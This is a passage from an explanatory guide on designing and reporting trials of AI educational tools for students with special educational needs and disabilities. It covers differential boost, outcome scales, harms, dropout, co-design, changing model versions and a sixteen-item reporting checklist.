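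Because a lottery decides the order in which students start the program, we can calculate how likely that order is to match the jumps in their scores by luck. Four students can start in 24 different orders. If the program did nothing, their scores would have been the same in any order, so the chance of drawing the order that best matches the jumps would be 1 in 24, or about 4%. With three students there are only six orders, so even a perfect match could happen by luck 17% of the time.

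The example still leaves open whether the program itself caused the improvement. If an adult began sitting with each student on the day the program started, the adult's attention could also explain it. Researchers could address this by giving every student the same time with an adult from week 1. Measuring the students for more weeks would not make up for having so few of them. Four successes do not show how a typical student with an intellectual disability would respond, and the design does not compare the students with their classmates.

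If a tool gives access instead of teaching a skill, researchers can test it by switching it on and off for the same student. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004), a US review of exam accommodations, lists two experiments that alternated conditions this way, and students with disabilities gained more than others in both. The earlier suggestion to try text-to-speech on two similar passages uses the same method, and would be more reliable with eight passages. The method wouldn't work for the reading tutor, because Ana will still know her new words when the program is off.

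### Must a tool help disabled students more than others?

Researchers who study exam accommodations have long used their own interaction test, "differential boost", which holds that a fair accommodation should raise the scores of students with disabilities more than those of other students. Cawthon, Ho and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Constructs and Effects of Accommodations on Accommodated Test Scores*, trace the idea to work by Phillips in 1994. The National Research Council describes a stricter version, in which other students should gain little or nothing. The reasoning is that if extra time would help everyone, giving it only to some students is unfair.

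Few accommodations fully meet the strict version. Of the 14 experiments on students with disabilities in the Council's table, six found the expected pattern, two found it in part and six did not. The Council drew on a review, *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, in which Sireci, Li and Scarpati concluded that students without disabilities typically benefit too, especially from extra time. They proposed the looser version, in which students with disabilities need only gain more than other students.

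Even the looser version can mislead, because a boost in scores doesn't show that the test still measures the intended skill. The Council imagines a spelling test in which students may ask for a dictionary. If only students still learning English gain from it, the dictionary meets the criterion, although the test no longer measures spelling. An AI chatbot that rewrites essays might also meet it, by raising the marks of students with dysgraphia the most.

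The comparison group can also produce a misleading boost. Students who already score near the maximum have little room to improve. Sireci and colleagues also point out that in one study of simplified test questions, the gap narrowed because native English speakers did worse on the simplified version, not because students learning English did much better.

A more basic objection is that it is odd to reject a support because it also helps other students. If plain wording lets every student understand a mathematics question, it makes sense to use it for everyone. Dembitzer and Kettler (2018), in *Testing Adaptations*, argue that researchers should first define what a test is meant to measure and which other skills it requires, and that differential boost may not be the right evidence to start with.

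An independent measure of the same ability is often more informative than a gain in test scores. The Council describes research from the 1980s on US college admission tests, in which students with disabilities had up to 12 hours for an exam that normally took about three. Students with learning disabilities later earned lower college grades than their scores had predicted, and the shortfall was larger for those who had used more extra time. Their school grades predicted their college grades well, which suggests that the time limits had been too generous.

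The research is still unsettled. NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations* found only 13 studies published in 2024, eight of them dissertations.

Differential boost is useful when an exam board has to decide whether some students may use an AI tool that others may not, such as dictation in a history exam. The board should first check that the tool does not affect the skill being tested. Differential boost is much less suited to teaching. A reading tutor that raises every student's score by 0.2 SD gives no differential boost, but withholding it from anyone would make no sense. Students with SEN need to gain more than others only if the tool is claimed to narrow the attainment gap.

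### Choosing what to measure

A test that students with SEN cannot take properly will not show what they have learned, as happened when Maya took the quiz with no read-aloud button. Students in both groups in a trial therefore need their usual accommodations on every test, including the one at the start.

Researchers also have to record whether students used their accommodations, because many students entitled to one do not use it. *Universal by Design* (Ogut, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined the computer logs of a US eighth-grade mathematics test. Of 1,670 students with disabilities who were entitled to extra time, about 530 used it, and they answered roughly four percentage points more of the questions correctly than those who did not. Text-to-speech made no clear difference for students with disabilities.

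Logs like these cannot show whether a tool caused a difference in results, because students chose whether to use it. Students who opened the on-screen equation editor were over 20 percentage points less likely to get the question right. Ogut and colleagues suggest that the editor may distract students, but students may have needed it for harder questions, and adjusting for a three-level difficulty rating would not fully correct for that.

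Ordinary tests fail completely for students with the most severe needs, who may score zero before and after a year of real progress. Take Sam, an invented ten-year-old who does not speak and is learning to choose between two activities with a communication aid that follows his eyes. His teacher and the researchers could agree on small steps in advance:

| Step | What Sam does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shows no consistent response |
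| 1 | Looks at a symbol after an adult moves the screen into view and points to it |
| 2 | Looks at a symbol after an adult names the two choices |
| 3 | Chooses without a prompt |
| 4 | Chooses without a prompt with an unfamiliar adult in another room |

Whoever scores the videos shouldn't know whether Sam had already started using the aid's new AI features, because a hopeful teacher may mistake a random glance for a choice. The scale shows whether Sam is progressing, but a step for him is not equal to a step for another child, so researchers shouldn't average scores from such scales into an effect size or compare them with his classmates' results. Measuring the progress of students with SEN is already an established practice. The Nuffield Foundation's *Raising educational outcomes for pupils with SEN and disabilities* describes a review by Van Herwegen and Dockrell of more than 400 studies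 of teaching approaches for these students.

To find out whether a gain lasts, researchers have to test students again after some weeks or months without the tool. In many trials, they promise the comparison group the tool as soon as the trial ends. This makes it easier to recruit schools, but it means there is no longer a comparison group without the tool by the time of the follow-up test. Researchers can avoid this by delaying the offer until after that test, though the comparison group then has to wait longer for the tool.

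Evaluators should plan to measure harms as carefully as benefits. In the SEND Review trial, pupils with SEND in the programme schools reported slightly lower well-being. The finding is insecure, but the evaluators would have missed it if they had measured only exam marks. With AI tools, researchers should count correct answers that the software marked wrong, hours with a specialist that students lost, and students who gave up in distress. Small studies cannot rule out rare harms. If a harm affects none of 150 students with SEN, its true rate could still be as high as 2%.

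Dropout can itself be a harm, and an overall rate can hide how much of it occurs among students with SEN. Suppose a trial of 1,000 students loses 100, a rate of 10% that might well satisfy the What Works Clearinghouse. If 45 of them are among the 150 students with SEN, the trial has lost 30% of the students with SEN and only 6.5% of the others. Those who left may be the students who could not operate the tool. Tong and colleagues show how to allow for expected dropout when choosing the number of classes, but a larger trial does not recover the missing students' results. Researchers should also ask these students why they stopped.

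### Disabled students as co-designers

Researchers who have never used a screen reader or a communication aid are likely to choose the wrong tasks and outcomes. Disabled students can correct these choices if they join the study before its plan is fixed. A trial that measured only reading scores, for example, would have missed that some of the Swedish students were embarrassed to use a tablet in class. A deaf student might point out that captions of the teacher's speech are of little use in group work. A student with ADHD might say that a 90-minute test measures her stamina.

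Published frameworks for evaluating AI in education do not yet show how to test whether a tool benefits these students. In *Rethinking AI Evaluation through TEACH-AI*, Ding and Magerko (2025) drew on 126 publications to propose ten things to assess. One is accessibility, for which they suggest measures such as comprehension scores and how easily students can navigate by keyboard. They call the framework primarily conceptual and leave co-design to future work. Their checklist has only one question on accessibility, whether the system adapts to the user's needs, and a student who has never seen a better tool may find it hard to answer.

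Schools should pay students who help design a tool and its trial, or give them credit. They should include some students who do not speak or who dislike technology, since enthusiastic volunteers will miss what puts others off. These students can make the tool easier to use and the trial more relevant, but their approval is not evidence that the tool teaches anything. Students who helped build the tool should not be participants in its trial.

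### When the tool changes during the trial

A trial may take two years, while a supplier may change the model behind its tutor every few months. Even a change that schools cannot see may matter. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an AI tutor in a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Both used GPT-4, and only the developers' instructions differed. The newer version first looked for likely misconceptions on a list written by the teachers.

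Ratings of the tutor's feedback quality changed little, but the share of sentences that students acted on was 9 to 21 percentage points higher with the newer version, depending on the assignment. Students applied its suggestions correctly more often on the first two assignments, less often on the fourth, and about equally often on the other two. The versions ran a year apart with different students, so the instructions may not explain all of these differences. Niousha and colleagues measured how students used the feedback, not what they learned, and give no separate results for disabled students.

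If the supplier freezes the tool's version for the length of the trial, the result is easy to interpret, but schools may no longer be able to buy that version by the time the result is published. If the supplier keeps updating the tool, the result is an average over several versions and may not be accurate for any of them. Researchers can at least record the date of each update and compare results before and after it, provided that both arms of the trial were running throughout. Comparing this year's users with last year's cannot separate the effect of the update from everything else that changed.

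A tool does not need a new trial after every update. Evaluators can rerun a set of recorded voices or sample questions in hours, and watch twenty students use the new version in days. If these checks give the same results as before, it is reasonable to rely on the old trial for a while. An update that changes how the tool teaches, for instance by letting it give answers it used to withhold, does require a new trial.

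### A reporting checklist

A school or reviewer should be able to find each of these in the report of a trial:

1. The purpose of the tool: access, a skill, or staff time.
2. The product, its version, the model behind it, its settings, and the date of every update.
3. The number of students with SEN in each arm, by type of need, with the definition used and the number with more than one need.
4. Who was excluded, and why.
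5. Which assistive technology students used with the tool, and how many could finish a set task without help.
6. What the comparison group did, and for how many hours.
7. How the researchers assigned students, classes or schools.
8. Hours of use and adult help, separately for students with and without SEN.
9. The effect on students with SEN, with its 95% interval.
10. The difference between that effect and the effect on other students, with its interval, the smallest difference that the trial could detect, and whether the researchers registered the test in advance.
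11. The attainment gap within the same schools, with and without the tool.
12. Results on an unaided test, the accommodations that students used on it, and how long after the last session they took it.
13. Dropout in each arm for students with and without SEN, with their reasons.
14. Harms, including specialist time lost.
15. What disabled students changed in the tool or the study.
16. Who paid for the study, and who holds the data.
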